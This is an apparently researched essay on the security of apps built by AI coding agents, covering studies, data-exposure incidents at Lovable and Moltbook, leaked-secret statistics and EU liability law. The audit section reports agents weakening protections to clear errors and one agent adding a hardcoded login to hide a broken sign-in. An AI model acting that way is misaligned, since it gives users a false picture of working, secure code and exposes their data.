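If programmers add security only when asked, users have to ask for it, and they seldom do. *WildCode Revisited* used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. ChatGPT wrote code in 82,843 of the roughly 838,000 conversations.

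The researchers ran a scanner over the code to find known unsafe patterns. They then removed the code from the English conversations and had a language model sort the users' messages by purpose, such as writing new code, fixing bugs or secure coding. Most messages asked for new code or a bug fix.

The scanner flagged code in 1,214 English conversations. The language model classed only six of the follow-up messages in those conversations as being about secure coding. It may have missed some, and the scanner's warnings include false alarms, but the errors would have to be very large to change the finding that users rarely brought up security in these conversations.

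These users might have accepted security even though they did not ask for it. Some were probably doing exercises that would never go online, and others had no way to notice a flaw. Even when users could see a problem, they did not always find the cause. ChatGPT sometimes wrote programs that relied on nonexistent software packages. The researchers read the English conversations where this happened and found that users kept asking about the error messages, and none suspected that the package was invented.

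ChatGPT did not reliably raise the subject either. The researchers found 30 cases in which Java code loaded stored objects without a security check, which can let an attacker run code if the data comes from outside. ChatGPT did not discuss the danger in any of those conversations.

Some users also created risks by pasting real secrets into the chat. After filtering out placeholders and checking the rest by hand, the researchers found 84 such conversations, containing 34 different keys. An assistant that receives a working key has to decide where to put it, usually without instruction from the user.

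The models in the collection, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are long out of date, but users' habits may not have changed as much. People who asked a chatbot for code in 2023 had to copy it somewhere and run it themselves. App builders have removed that step, so their customers probably know less about programming and have even less idea what to ask. (The AI company Cohere gave the researchers about $1,000 in credits, but for a separate experiment on prompts.)

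### Programmers working with an assistant

Studies of people who write code with an AI assistant come closer to a direct comparison. In the best known, by Perry and colleagues, people with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code but were more inclined to think it was safe, according to Kadam's summary. Sandoval and colleagues, in *Lost at C* (2023), found that an assistant had only a small effect on security when students wrote a shopping-list program in C.

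The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Perry and colleagues set several short problems, such as encrypting a message or querying a database, where the programmer has to choose a safe method and an assistant can suggest an unsafe one. The shopping list task was a single exercise in managing memory, and its typical flaws are mistakes that students also make without an assistant.

Both studies used early OpenAI models that offered suggestions, which a person could accept, edit or ignore. A current agent writes the whole app, and a vibe coder may not read any of it, so the finding about the code is weak evidence about today's products. The finding about confidence may still hold, because a user who can't judge the code can still judge the app only by its visible behaviour.

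Misplaced confidence is also common without AI. In the closing survey of the 2019 experiment, 30 freelancers said that they store passwords securely even if nobody asks, but 14 of them had first submitted code that did not store them securely.

Repeating these experiments with vibe coders would be difficult. A researcher can give professional developers the same job with and without an agent, then attack the code they produce. But most people like the volunteer would produce no app without an agent, so there would be little to compare.

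### Which people to compare with

Some comparisons look at code instead of people, and their results depend heavily on how the researchers chose the human-written code. Kadam describes a study by Asare and colleagues, who gave GitHub Copilot situations in which human developers had introduced vulnerabilities into C and C++ programs. Copilot repeated the flaw more often than it produced the repaired version, but not every time. Because the researchers chose only cases in which humans had introduced a flaw, this result does not show that Copilot writes more secure code than people do.

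SusVibes has the same limitation, since its tasks also come from programmers' past mistakes. Kadam tested 13 current models and found that the leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten of these tasks. The benchmark doesn't show whether a different set of programmers would have done better or worse than the agents.

Another study avoids this problem by following projects over time. It compared changes in GitHub projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor with changes in similar projects over the same period. According to Kadam, adoption led to a large but temporary increase in development speed and a lasting increase in scanner warnings and code complexity. This is fairly good evidence that AI help made the code worse in some respects. But the warnings cover all kinds of quality problems, so the study does not show that the projects became less secure.

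The evidence that assistants are no worse than people is strongest for routine protections such as password hashing, and when the people are students or inexpensive freelancers. The evidence that assistants are worse comes mainly from Perry and colleagues' older experiment and from indirect signs such as the Cursor warnings. There is little evidence either way on the club's main problem, which is who may read the members' table. The Bonn experiments did not test access rules, and a programmer who forgets to hash a password might still think to ask who should see the medical notes.

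A freelancer may also be the wrong comparison. Without an assistant, the volunteer would probably not have hired anyone. The club would have passed round a sheet of paper, shared a spreadsheet or used an existing form service. A sheet of paper has no access control, but a stranger on the internet can't read it. The app could be less safe for the runners than these alternatives, even if it is as secure as most freelancers' work.

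Average behaviour does not settle what an assistant should do. Most of the unprompted programmers stored passwords badly, and no security expert takes that as a reason to accept bad storage. If an assistant can do better with almost no extra effort, matching the average freelancer is a low target. But even if a careful company developer put a login on every page that holds personal data, that would not show that a mock-up with invented members needs one.

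The students and freelancers often assumed that somebody else, such as a supervisor, a security expert or the client, would ask for security if it mattered. A volunteer using an app builder has no supervisor or security expert and is also the client.

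## Exposed data and leaked credentials in deployed apps

Benchmarks test code that nobody depends on, so researchers have to examine live apps to learn what happens once real people have entered their details. In the most thorough of these studies, Deng and colleagues audited 200 live web apps written almost entirely by AI. They found 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 182 of the apps (91%) had at least one.

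### How the audit worked

Deng and colleagues started with public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that carried traces of Claude Code or Lovable. They kept a project only if AI had made the first commit, which is a saved set of changes, and at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. This left 9,041 applications. Of these, 8,695 were web apps, 984 of which were online, and the researchers drew their 200 at random from those. They then looked for flaws in four steps:

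1. Two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, each examined every app twice, using a different set of security instructions each time. Their 800 reports listed 11,150 possible flaws.
2. The researchers merged duplicates with help from AI and checked each project's history to keep only flaws that AI had introduced. This left 2,125 candidates.
3. Another agent read the code around each candidate, then tried a harmless test on the live app. It passed on 1,287.
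4. Two of the researchers checked each remaining candidate separately and kept it only if both judged that somebody could exploit it.

The last two steps removed 44% of the candidates, so an AI auditor's unfiltered list of flaws may be far too long. The audit probably missed few real flaws. Two outside security researchers examined 20 of the projects without seeing the results and found nothing new, and the same process found about 96% of the known flaws in a practice app.

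The 91% figure includes apps with only minor flaws, although Deng and colleagues rated about two-thirds of all the flaws high or critical. Broken access control, found in 64% of the apps, is more relevant to the running club because it covers an open members' table. One of the affected apps belonged to a healthcare provider and exposed a large amount of customer information. The 15 apps with up to 5,000 lines of code averaged about two flaws each, compared with 12 for those with more than 20,000 lines.

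Because the sample was random, the share of flawed apps among all 984 is probably within about four percentage points of 91%. It is less clear how far the result applies to other apps, because the owners had all published their code, which most app-builder customers never do, and the researchers had excluded very small or undocumented projects. The researchers covered only two tools, though the main results were similar for both.

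The audit also had no control group of apps written by people. Deng and colleagues list OWASP's figure for broken access control, 3.74% of applications, beside their own 64%, but warn against comparing the two directly. OWASP's data come mostly from automated tools, while this audit used four AI reviews and two human readers. Much of the gap may reflect differences in how thoroughly the apps were checked.

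### How the flaws got into the code

For each flaw, two of the researchers read the code, its comments and the project's history to work out the cause. Six causes account for 98% of the flaws.

| Cause | Flaws | Share of all flaws | Rated high or critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code broke a security rule that nobody had stated | 658 | 55.5% | 58% |
| The agent designed the app as a demonstration | 174 | 14.7% | 79% |
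| The agent added a protection in one place and missed others | 110 | 9.3% | 66% |
| The agent weakened a protection to clear an error | 100 | 8.4% | 77% |
| The agent left a necessary step to the user | 72 | 6.1% | 67% |
| The agent never finished temporary code | 50 | 4.2% | 90% |

Most of the flaws came from unstated rules, but those flaws were the least likely to be serious. The count also overstates how many separate misjudgements the agents made, because an agent that overlooks one rule can break it in many parts of the same app.

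In the demonstration cases, the agent treated a real app as a mock-up. This caused 174 flaws, more than three-quarters of them serious. One live app used the browser to store tokens for its users' accounts on another service. The tokens were disguised only with Base64, which anyone can reverse, and a comment in the code described this as being for a demo. The agent left out protection that real apps needed, whereas people who want assistants to build only what the user asked for worry about protection that a prototype doesn't need.

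In another app, a Supabase error had broken sign-in. The agent worked around the error by adding a second way to log in, with a fixed username and password written into the code, so the owner would have seen a login that worked again.

The steps left to users are routine for a programmer. One app saved backups of its database as files and left it to the owner to keep them out of the public copy of the code. The owner published the backups, which contained names, e-mail addresses and hashed passwords. The agent could have prevented this by excluding the files itself, whereas a better password function would not have helped.

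Only nine flaws came from an agent following an unsafe instruction. In one case, the agent followed a project's standing instructions to put a secret key in the code and disguise it with a simple cipher. The true number may be higher, since Deng and colleagues could count an instruction only if it was still in the project's files. Still, there is little sign in the audit that users asked for insecure apps.

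### Missing row rules in 170 Lovable apps

The best-known case began with Linkable, a Lovable site that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal websites. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) describes finding on 20 March 2025 that a visitor could read the site's whole table of users, including about 500 e-mail addresses. Palmer worked for Replit, a Lovable competitor.

Palmer and a colleague then checked 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase. In 170 of them, or 10.3%, row-level security was missing or too weak to stop a stranger from reading data. The exposed material included names, phone numbers, payment details and API keys. They checked only home pages and did not sign in, so they could have missed other open tables. The 170 could also include projects whose owners meant the data to be public, because an automated check can't detect intent.

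At least one other outsider copied private data. On 14 April, an engineer at the software company Palantir independently found the same weakness and posted about it after extracting home addresses, API keys and the amounts people owed. Palmer cited this as evidence of active exploitation in a formal notice to Lovable and Supabase. It looks more like a demonstration than a theft because the engineer made the finding public, but someone else could have taken the same data without disclosing it.

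By Palmer's account, Lovable first denied the problem on social media, then deleted its posts and temporarily took Linkable down. Lovable acknowledged an email about the wider problem but never gave a substantive reply. In late April it released a security scan, which at that point checked whether a table had any row rule but not whether the rule worked. A month later, Palmer found that visitors who had not signed in to Linkable could still read its data and add new records, including one that marked Palmer's account as paid.

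Palmer published the findings at the end of May as CVE-2025-48757, an entry in a public list of vulnerabilities. The entry, which Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE) reproduces in *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. It also records that Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data.

### Moltbook's open database

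Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post and comment while people watch. It drew wide attention in January 2026, and its founder announced that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that a few days later the company's researchers found the site's database exposed. The site stored its data with Supabase, and its pages contained a key that is meant to be public. But row-level security was missing, so anyone with the key could read and write every table.

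One missing protection on Moltbook exposed 1.5 million tokens, each of which would let a stranger take over an agent's account. It also exposed about 35,000 e-mail addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Some of those conversations contained working credentials for other companies' services, such as OpenAI keys, because users had assumed the messages were private.

Wiz reported the problem on the evening of 31 January, and within an hour and a half the site's maintainer made a first repair, which secured three tables. A second repair secured four more, but anyone could still edit any post, which Wiz confirmed by changing one. After a third repair, the researchers found three more exposed tables, one of which held almost 30,000 e-mail addresses. The maintainer made the last repair just under three hours after the report.

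The response was fast, but it took four attempts, even with a team of specialists helping. The maintainer had to find and close each table separately, which would have been unnecessary if the database had kept tables closed by default. A volunteer who heard about one open table would probably close only that one.

Wiz does not report any misuse. It notes that anyone could have changed posts and votes while the database was open, so nobody can be sure which were genuine. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently found the same weakness. Wiz does not name the coding assistant that built the site, so the case is not evidence against any particular vendor.

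### An education app with its login reversed

In February 2026, Taimur Khan, an entrepreneur with a software engineering background, found 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical, in an education app that Lovable hosted and had featured on its Discover page. According to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*, the app exposed 18,697 user records. These included 4,538 student accounts, some from UC Berkeley and UC Davis, and some of the users were probably children.

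The worst flaw was a reversed login check that admitted anonymous visitors and refused signed-in users. Most missing protections don't show in ordinary use, but anyone who tried the affected function while signed in could have noticed this one. By then, the app's listing page had logged more than 100,000 views.

Khan showed that a stranger could reach the records, but not that a criminal had. SC Media's *Lovable platform faces scrutiny over app vulnerabilities and data leak* reported Lovable's position that users are responsible for dealing with security problems before they publish. That does not explain why the company was promoting an app with six critical flaws to other customers when it could have run its existing security scan first.

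### Public projects that showed their chats

The April 2026 dispute was about Lovable's own platform, not the code in customers' apps. Access control on the chats in public projects had lapsed in February, and Lovable made all existing projects private in April.

Lovable first said that public projects had once worked this way by design. In a statement reported in The Stack's *Lovable spews user data*, the company said that until May 2025 public projects had shown both their code and their chats, which it had considered similar to public projects on GitHub. It said it had since realised that this confused people, because many users thought "public" meant only that others could see the finished app.

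That misunderstanding is easy to believe. The volunteer at the running club would want a public page and would have no reason to think that "public" also covered a conversation about members' epilepsy or a pasted mail key. A programmer who uses GitHub would be more likely to guess that it did. The Next Web reported that employees of Nvidia, Microsoft, Uber and Spotify had accounts linked to affected projects, so the problem was not limited to hobbyists. It is less clear how many chats contained anything sensitive, or whether anyone other than researchers read them.

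### Keys in public code

Secrets can also leak through source code. GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting leaked secrets, checks new public code on GitHub each year. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Much of the increase came from the growing amount of code, since the number of secrets per project hardly changed.

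GitGuardian also compared commits made using Claude Code to other commits. It identified the Claude Code commits by a label naming the AI as co-author or by an account belonging to the AI, so it counted unlabelled code pasted from a chatbot as human-written.

| Period in 2025 | Commits made with Claude Code | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Whole year | 3.2% leaked a secret | 1.5% across all public commits |
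| August, the peak | 31 secrets per 1,000 commits | About 13 per 1,000 human commits |
| December | 13 secrets per 1,000 commits | About the same for human commits |

The yearly figure, the one most often repeated, doesn't fit well with the monthly ones. If 3.2% of commits leaked a secret, the year averaged at least 32 secrets per 1,000 commits, which is higher than any of the monthly figures. GitGuardian must have counted the two differently, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact size of the gap.

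By December, the gap had closed. GitGuardian notes that the fall followed the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September and suggests that the model or the software around it had improved. But labelled commits also rose from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December, and the later users may have had different habits.

For much of the year, commits made with Claude Code also contained about twice as many lines as human ones, so they had about twice as many places for a secret to appear. Per line of code, the two may have leaked secrets at about the same rate. GitGuardian contradicts itself on whether the size difference lasted, saying in one place that the AI commits remained larger and in another that the sizes had evened out by the end of the year.

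In a summary of its findings, GitGuardian warns against reading the gap as "a simple tool failure", because developers still control what they publish. That is reasonable for a programmer who reviews a commit before sending it, but less so for someone who asks an agent to save the project and never sees a list of files.

Some leaks come from following setup guides. In 2025, GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in settings files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other services, and confirmed that 2,117 still worked. Several popular guides had shown users how to put a key directly into the file, and an assistant that learns from such guides is likely to put keys there too.

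These figures describe code on GitHub, but a key that is missing there can still be in the page that every visitor downloads. For live apps, the numbers are smaller and less certain. Lederer, in *We scanned 1,764 vibe-coded apps. 453 had critical vulnerabilities*, reports API keys in the browser code of 17 of 251 apps hosted by Bolt and 18 of 67 on Vercel, but in none of the Lovable apps. Lederer attributes this to Lovable sending such requests through a server by default. If so, the platform is preventing a mistake that its customers would never have noticed. But a scanner may flag keys that are meant to be public, and 67 apps is a small sample. Lederer is also promoting a scanner.

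### Why scans of live apps disagree

Several companies have scanned far more apps than Deng and colleagues audited. Their headline results range from about 1% to 98%. Most of these companies sell security products and so benefit from reporting high numbers, but the results differ mainly because the companies counted different things.

Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) has the highest figure. The company, which sells security tools, scanned sites that use Supabase and found at least one flaw in 1,046 of them. All 1,046 lacked the Permissions-Policy header, which tells browsers to switch off features such as the camera. Symbiotic Security itself rates this flaw as low in severity, yet testing for it alone would have produced the same 98% figure.

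Symbiotic's more serious categories also need to be read with care. It gives a high severity rating to the presence of Supabase's public key in a page, which it found on 308 sites, although it explains elsewhere that the key is public by design. It also reports that anyone could delete records on 172 sites but read whole tables on only 39, which is an odd combination. The database can refuse a deletion without returning an error, so a scanner that looks only for errors may have counted some refusals as successes. Symbiotic says it altered no data, which makes it hard to know how many of the 172 sites actually allowed deletion.

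The Israeli security company Red Access found about 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive company data. Axios confirmed several examples in *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), including an app with a Brazilian bank's financial information and another with a British cabinet supplier's customer service conversations. Red Access also described an app with conversations involving patients at a children's care facility.

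These apps often lacked just a login. Red Access said that some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that a public app being accessible is "expected behavior" and that users can change the setting with one click. Base44 said that two of the apps were public because their owners wanted them to be. Base44 and Lovable complained that Red Access had not given them the addresses they needed to investigate, and Masad complained that Replit had received only 24 hours' notice and no list of affected users.

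An open web page is not automatically a leak, as the vendors say. But it is hard to believe that a hospital meant to publish summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, and some of the apps Axios had seen went offline within days, after the companies heard about them.

Two scans from the autumn of 2026 looked directly for open databases. In one, the security company UpGuard could read 16,326 Supabase databases without a password, according to *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (Loupia, 2026). UpGuard blamed apps built by coding agents. Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a sales page for another scanner, adds that UpGuard had checked about 300,000 websites and found personal data in 9,104 of the databases. The scan included websites that used Supabase whether or not AI had written them, so it doesn't show that AI-built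 apps are worse than others. UpGuard also looked for only one kind of table on each site, and could have missed many.

The other scan was by Crissy Field, a security company in Hamburg, working with the newspaper Handelsblatt. Cornelißen (2026), in *Lovable-Apps*, reports that the company identified 159,041 Lovable projects, of which 34,545 used Supabase. Of the projects with Supabase, 24,664 (71%) sent database records to anyone who opened the page, without requiring a login. This count includes normal pages, such as a shop that displays its products. Records from 7,403 projects included e-mail addresses. One forum exposed more than 80,000 profiles, and the exposed data also included over 200,000 chat messages.

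Ganglani (2026), in *Lovable AI Data Leak*, describes the same research but puts the number of leaking apps at about 4,000, with passport scans among the exposed data. Some e-mail addresses on web pages are meant to be public, such as a business's contact address, so the lower number may be closer to the number of real leaks.

The next table compares what each study counted. Where the source gives only totals, the percentages are calculated from them.

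| Study | Who did it | What it examined | Broadest figure | Closest figure to the club's open table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbiotic Security | Seller of security tools | 1,072 AI-built sites using Supabase | 98% had any flaw | 3.6% had tables that anyone could read |
| Deng and colleagues | Independent, Microsoft and university researchers | 200 live apps with public code | 91% had any flaw | 64% had broken access control |
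| Crissy Field | Security company, with a newspaper | 34,545 Lovable projects using Supabase | 71% sent records without a login | 21% sent records with e-mail addresses |
| Lederer | Promoter of a scanner | 1,764 AI-built apps | 26% had a critical flaw | 7% of Lovable apps and 6% of Bolt apps had open tables |
| Palmer | Employee of a competitor | 1,645 Lovable projects | 10% had missing or weak row rules | The same 10% |
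| UpGuard | Security company | About 300,000 sites using Supabase | 5% had a readable database | 3% had readable personal data |
| Red Access | Security company | 380,000 public apps and other items | 1.3% held sensitive company data | The same 1.3% |

The figures in the last column are much less dramatic than the headlines. Apart from the audit, the studies suggest that a stranger could read data in about 1% to 21% of the apps, and most of the figures are 10% or lower. The studies measured different things, though. For example, UpGuard's sites include many that people wrote by hand, and Red Access's total includes items that may have had no database.

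The audit's 64% is higher partly because Deng and colleagues read the code, while an outside scan covers only what a visitor without an account can reach. If the club's table is closed to strangers but lets any signed-in runner read everyone's medical notes, an outside scan will probably miss the problem, but a person reading the access rules could spot it. Broken access control also includes many flaws besides open tables, some of them minor.

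Lederer's article also gives different numbers of apps in its title (1,764) and its text (1,003). Among the 1,003 apps, 183 of the 190 critical findings were open tables. The rest included two Replit apps that gave out other people's bookings or health records without checking who was asking. Row-level security might not have prevented this, because the apps' own server code was answering the requests.

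### Exposure and proven harm

Almost everything in these studies is exposure, meaning that a stranger could have read or changed the data. In a few cases, someone outside the company is known to have done so: the Palantir engineer, Palmer, Khan, the researchers at Wiz and the journalists at Axios, all of whom were looking for weaknesses or checking reports of them. None of the incidents described here has a confirmed victim of fraud or blackmail.

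That is weaker reassurance than it sounds, because somebody who copies an open table sends the database the same kind of request as an ordinary visitor, and the running club has nobody watching for unusual traffic. If a runner later received a convincing call from a fake insurance company, neither the runner nor the police would have much reason to suspect the sign-up page. Researchers who find an open table usually can't tell who accessed it before them.

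Exposing some data is harmful in itself. A runner who has told only the organiser about a medical condition is harmed if one neighbour reads about it, even if no money is stolen. A list of restaurant bookings is less sensitive. Red Access's findings included an app for planning a couple's holiday in Belgium, which should not be counted as equal to a hospital's patient records.

The evidence of harm from stolen credentials is firmer, although it is not specific to AI-built apps. In the Shai-Hulud 2 attack, criminals hid malicious code in software packages that programmers install, and the code collected secrets from the machines it reached. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 of those machines and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. More than half of the machines were automated build systems rather than people's own computers.

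Leaked keys can also keep working for years. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. Their owners may not have known about the leak, or may have feared that replacing the key would break something. If the club's mail key leaks, moving it to the server removes it from the page, but anyone who has already copied it can keep sending messages until someone cancels it.

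## Who is responsible under contracts and law

If a stranger reads the runners' medical notes, who has to deal with the consequences depends on the contract the volunteer accepted when signing up for the app builder, and on laws that may apply regardless of its terms.

### What the vendors' terms require of users

Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2026), which took effect in August, make users "solely responsible for reviewing, validating, and using" the AI's output, and also responsible for the apps they publish. Lovable doesn't guarantee that its services are secure or that the AI's code suits its purpose. Where the law allows, it limits its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, which is $0 for a volunteer on the free plan.

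The terms also prohibit sensitive data unless the customer's plan or a separate agreement permits it. The members' medical notes probably count, since the prohibition covers "special or sensitive categories of data" and EU law puts health data in a special category. Customers agree that if they break this rule, they will cover claims against Lovable that arise from the data. The volunteer could therefore breach the contract by collecting medical notes from runners, even if the field Lovable generated for them works as requested.

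Anthropic's terms for individuals cover Claude Code on the Free, Pro and Max plans, according to the company's list of legal documents. The standard version, *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), disclaims any warranty of security and limits Anthropic's liability to the greater of six months' fees or $100. Users must also cover Anthropic's losses from claims over products they build with the service.

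The European edition of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) has a similar limit of €100 but leaves out that last obligation. It also preserves customers' legal right to a service of satisfactory quality. It bars commercial use, so a European who builds an app to sell would need Anthropic's commercial terms.

Replit publishes a table of responsibilities under which the company writes the code and the customer must check that it is correct and secure.

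| Question | Lovable | Replit | Claude Code on a personal plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must check the code? | The user | The user | The user |
| Who is responsible for the published app? | The user | The user, including its access control, legal compliance and security testing | The user |
| What does the vendor promise about security? | No guarantee | "Reasonable controls and secure defaults" for its own agent and platform | No warranty beyond consumers' legal rights |

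Replit says that access control and a few other matters "depend on context only you have". That is true of who may read the medical notes, but not of how the app stores passwords. Replit also tells customers to read the code the agent wrote, especially the parts that handle logins and data, but many of them can't.

### Responsibility without the ability to carry it out

Deng and colleagues describe a responsibility misalignment in which the agent does most of the design and programming, but the user remains responsible for security review, deployment and maintenance, often without the skill to do any of them. They want agents to check automatically, before an app goes online, for critical safeguards such as keeping files of secrets out of public code and replacing default passwords. But they leave some responsibility with users, advising them to treat generated apps as prototypes and not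 casually expose them to real people.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave a general form of this argument in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), proposing that liability fall on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. That is clearly the vendor for password storage, and the volunteer for the deputy's access to medical notes, provided somebody asks. A single clause that makes either the user or the vendor responsible for everything is therefore hard to defend on these grounds.

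Vendors have a reason to limit their liability. A company that offers a free plan can't insure every app its customers might build or control what they do with the code. If it had to pay for every leak, it would probably raise prices or refuse to build anything that collects personal data.

The runners never accepted Lovable's terms, so the limit on liability does not bind them, but they would still need a legal ground for a claim. If they won a claim against Lovable over the medical notes, Lovable could try to recover the money from the volunteer. A European court might refuse to enforce a clause that made the volunteer pay, because unfair standard terms do not bind consumers in the EU.

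### The EU's duty to supply secure defaults

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices. Its first annex requires manufacturers to supply products in a secure-by-default configuration, unless they agree otherwise with a business customer for a tailor-made product. Manufacturers must also protect their products from unauthorised access and supply them without known exploitable vulnerabilities. They assess each product's risks to decide how these requirements apply.

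Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), a manufacturer is a person or company that develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name. Importers and distributors also have duties. The software company Sonar notes in *Does the CRA apply to AI-generated code?* that the requirements are the same whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

The Act entered into force in December 2024, but its duties start in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must supply secure defaults from 11 December 2027.

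In July 2026, the European Commission published guidance on what the Act covers. The guidance changed none of these dates and is not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, though national regulators will probably follow the Commission's reading (cyberresilienceact.eu, *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance*, 2026).

Under the guidance, the Act covers software that users obtain and run on their own devices. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the Act covers an app installed on a phone but generally not a web app used only in a browser. The Act also covers an online service if it supports an installed product, the manufacturer is responsible for the service's design, and the product would lose a function without the service.

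If the running club's members sign up through a commercially supplied phone app, the Act covers the app and probably the database behind it. If they sign up on a web page, the same database with the same missing row rules falls outside the Act, although the runners' notes are just as exposed. Nearly all the AI-built applications that Deng and colleagues collected were web apps, so the Act may not cover most of what vibe coders make. The EU regulates larger cloud providers under a separate law, NIS2, which does not cover an ordinary running club.

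### How the Act might treat apps and app builders

| Software | What the Act and guidance indicate | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| The club's free web page | Outside the Act | Little, unless the page also supports an installed app |
| A free phone app from the club | Outside the Act unless the club supplies it commercially | Whether requiring personal data makes the supply commercial |
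| A paid web app built with Lovable | Outside the Act if people use it only in a browser | Little, unless it also supports an installed app |
| A paid phone app built with Lovable | Covered, with the seller as manufacturer | What Lovable owes the seller |
| Lovable, used in a browser | Generally outside the Act | Whether it could count as part of a customer's product |
| Claude Code, or Lovable's desktop app | Probably covered, because users install it | Whether secure defaults include the apps it writes |

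A free app can still be commercial under the Act. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), free open-source software falls within the Act if its maker uses it to earn money from other products. The same is true if users must let the maker process their personal data for reasons other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A donation link alone does not bring software within the Act.

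The personal-data test comes from the Act's preamble, which does not limit it to open-source software. Read literally, it could cover a club's free phone app that needs members' names and medical notes to organise a run. But the test is presumably meant for companies that collect data instead of charging money, and a regulator would have little reason to apply it to the club.

Someone who sells a phone app under their own name is its manufacturer, even if Lovable's AI wrote every line. From December 2027, the seller must assess the app's security risks, document the assessment, test the app regularly, and fix vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use the app if that is shorter. The seller must already send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. Fines for breaking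 the core requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, according to Orbiq's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Small firms are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't ban vibe coding, since it doesn't require a human to write or read the code, though the law firm Bristows raises the possibility that its duties directly conflict with the practice in *Does the Cyber Resilience Act outlaw AI vibe coding*. A seller who can't read the code would have to rely on scans, outside testers or the app builder to show that it is secure.

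Frequent changes add to the difficulty. An update that opens a new external connection can count as a substantial modification if the original risk assessment did not foresee it. The law then treats the changed app as a new product, which needs a fresh assessment of the parts the change affects. A vibe coder can make such a change with one sentence, such as "let members pay online", and may not realise it has legal consequences.

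The duties an app builder like Lovable owes such a seller are also unclear. Manufacturers must take care when they use components from other suppliers, and those suppliers may have duties of their own. Lovable could be supplying a component or providing a service that helps the seller make one. The ready-made parts it puts into every app look more like components than the code its AI writes for a single customer does.

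The duty to supply secure defaults clearly covers an installed coding agent itself, including how it protects files on the user's computer. The Act's requirements concern the security of the product the manufacturer supplies, and the user's app is normally a different product. A regulator might still argue that a product meant for writing apps isn't secure if the apps it writes are not, but that would stretch the Act.

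### Compensation for defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Each country applies it through its own legislation, to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software however people use it, including through a browser, so it avoids the odd distinction between the club's phone app and its web page. Courts must consider relevant cybersecurity requirements when they decide whether a product was defective, and a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

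The directive would still do little for the runners if someone read their notes. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of personal files and other non-professional data. According to its preamble, an invasion of privacy does not create liability by itself. A runner who developed a recognised psychological illness after a leak might have a claim, but one who was only embarrassed would not. The club's free page probably also falls outside the directive, which applies only to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

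For a paid app, the seller is the most obvious defendant. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, and an app builder might count as one. The preamble excludes "the mere source code of software" because it treats source code as information. An app builder that hosts a running app may therefore be more exposed to liability than a chatbot that outputs code for someone to copy. Courts have not yet decided how to treat coding agents.

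### The duty to protect personal data

Data-protection law applies most directly to the club's open table. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, which here is normally the club. Article 32 requires the controller to protect the data in proportion to the risk. Article 25 requires it to ensure that, by default, personal data do not become accessible to an unlimited number of people without the individual's intervention. A table that anyone on the internet can read would almost certainly breach Article 25.

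Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, the GDPR applies to web pages and to groups that earn no money. It exempts purely personal or household activities, such as keeping friends' phone numbers, but a club's register of members' medical conditions is unlikely to qualify. British law imposes similar duties.

A company that hosts the database on the club's behalf is a processor, and Article 32 also applies to it. A host could traditionally argue that it only stored the data and that the customer decided who could read it. That argument is weaker for an app builder whose AI also wrote the access rules, but it is uncertain how much weaker. The GDPR's preamble encourages software makers to consider data protection when they design their products but does not require them to.

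The runners could also claim compensation from the club. In a December 2023 case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held that fear of future misuse can count as damage if the person proves it. It also held that a breach doesn't by itself show that security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove its measures were appropriate. A club that never knew its page needed row rules would find it very difficult to prove this.

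### Who has to supply the protection

EU law therefore leaves most of the responsibility for the volunteer's free web page with the club, much as the vendors' terms leave it with the user. The law gives the runners rights that the contracts do not, but it does little to correct the mismatch that Deng and colleagues describe.

The laws also don't specify whether the model, the platform or a person should provide the protection. A club can meet its GDPR duty if an assistant writes correct row rules without being asked, the database keeps new tables closed, or a member who understands databases checks the page. In each case the club remains the controller, and compliance depends on whether the data were properly protected.

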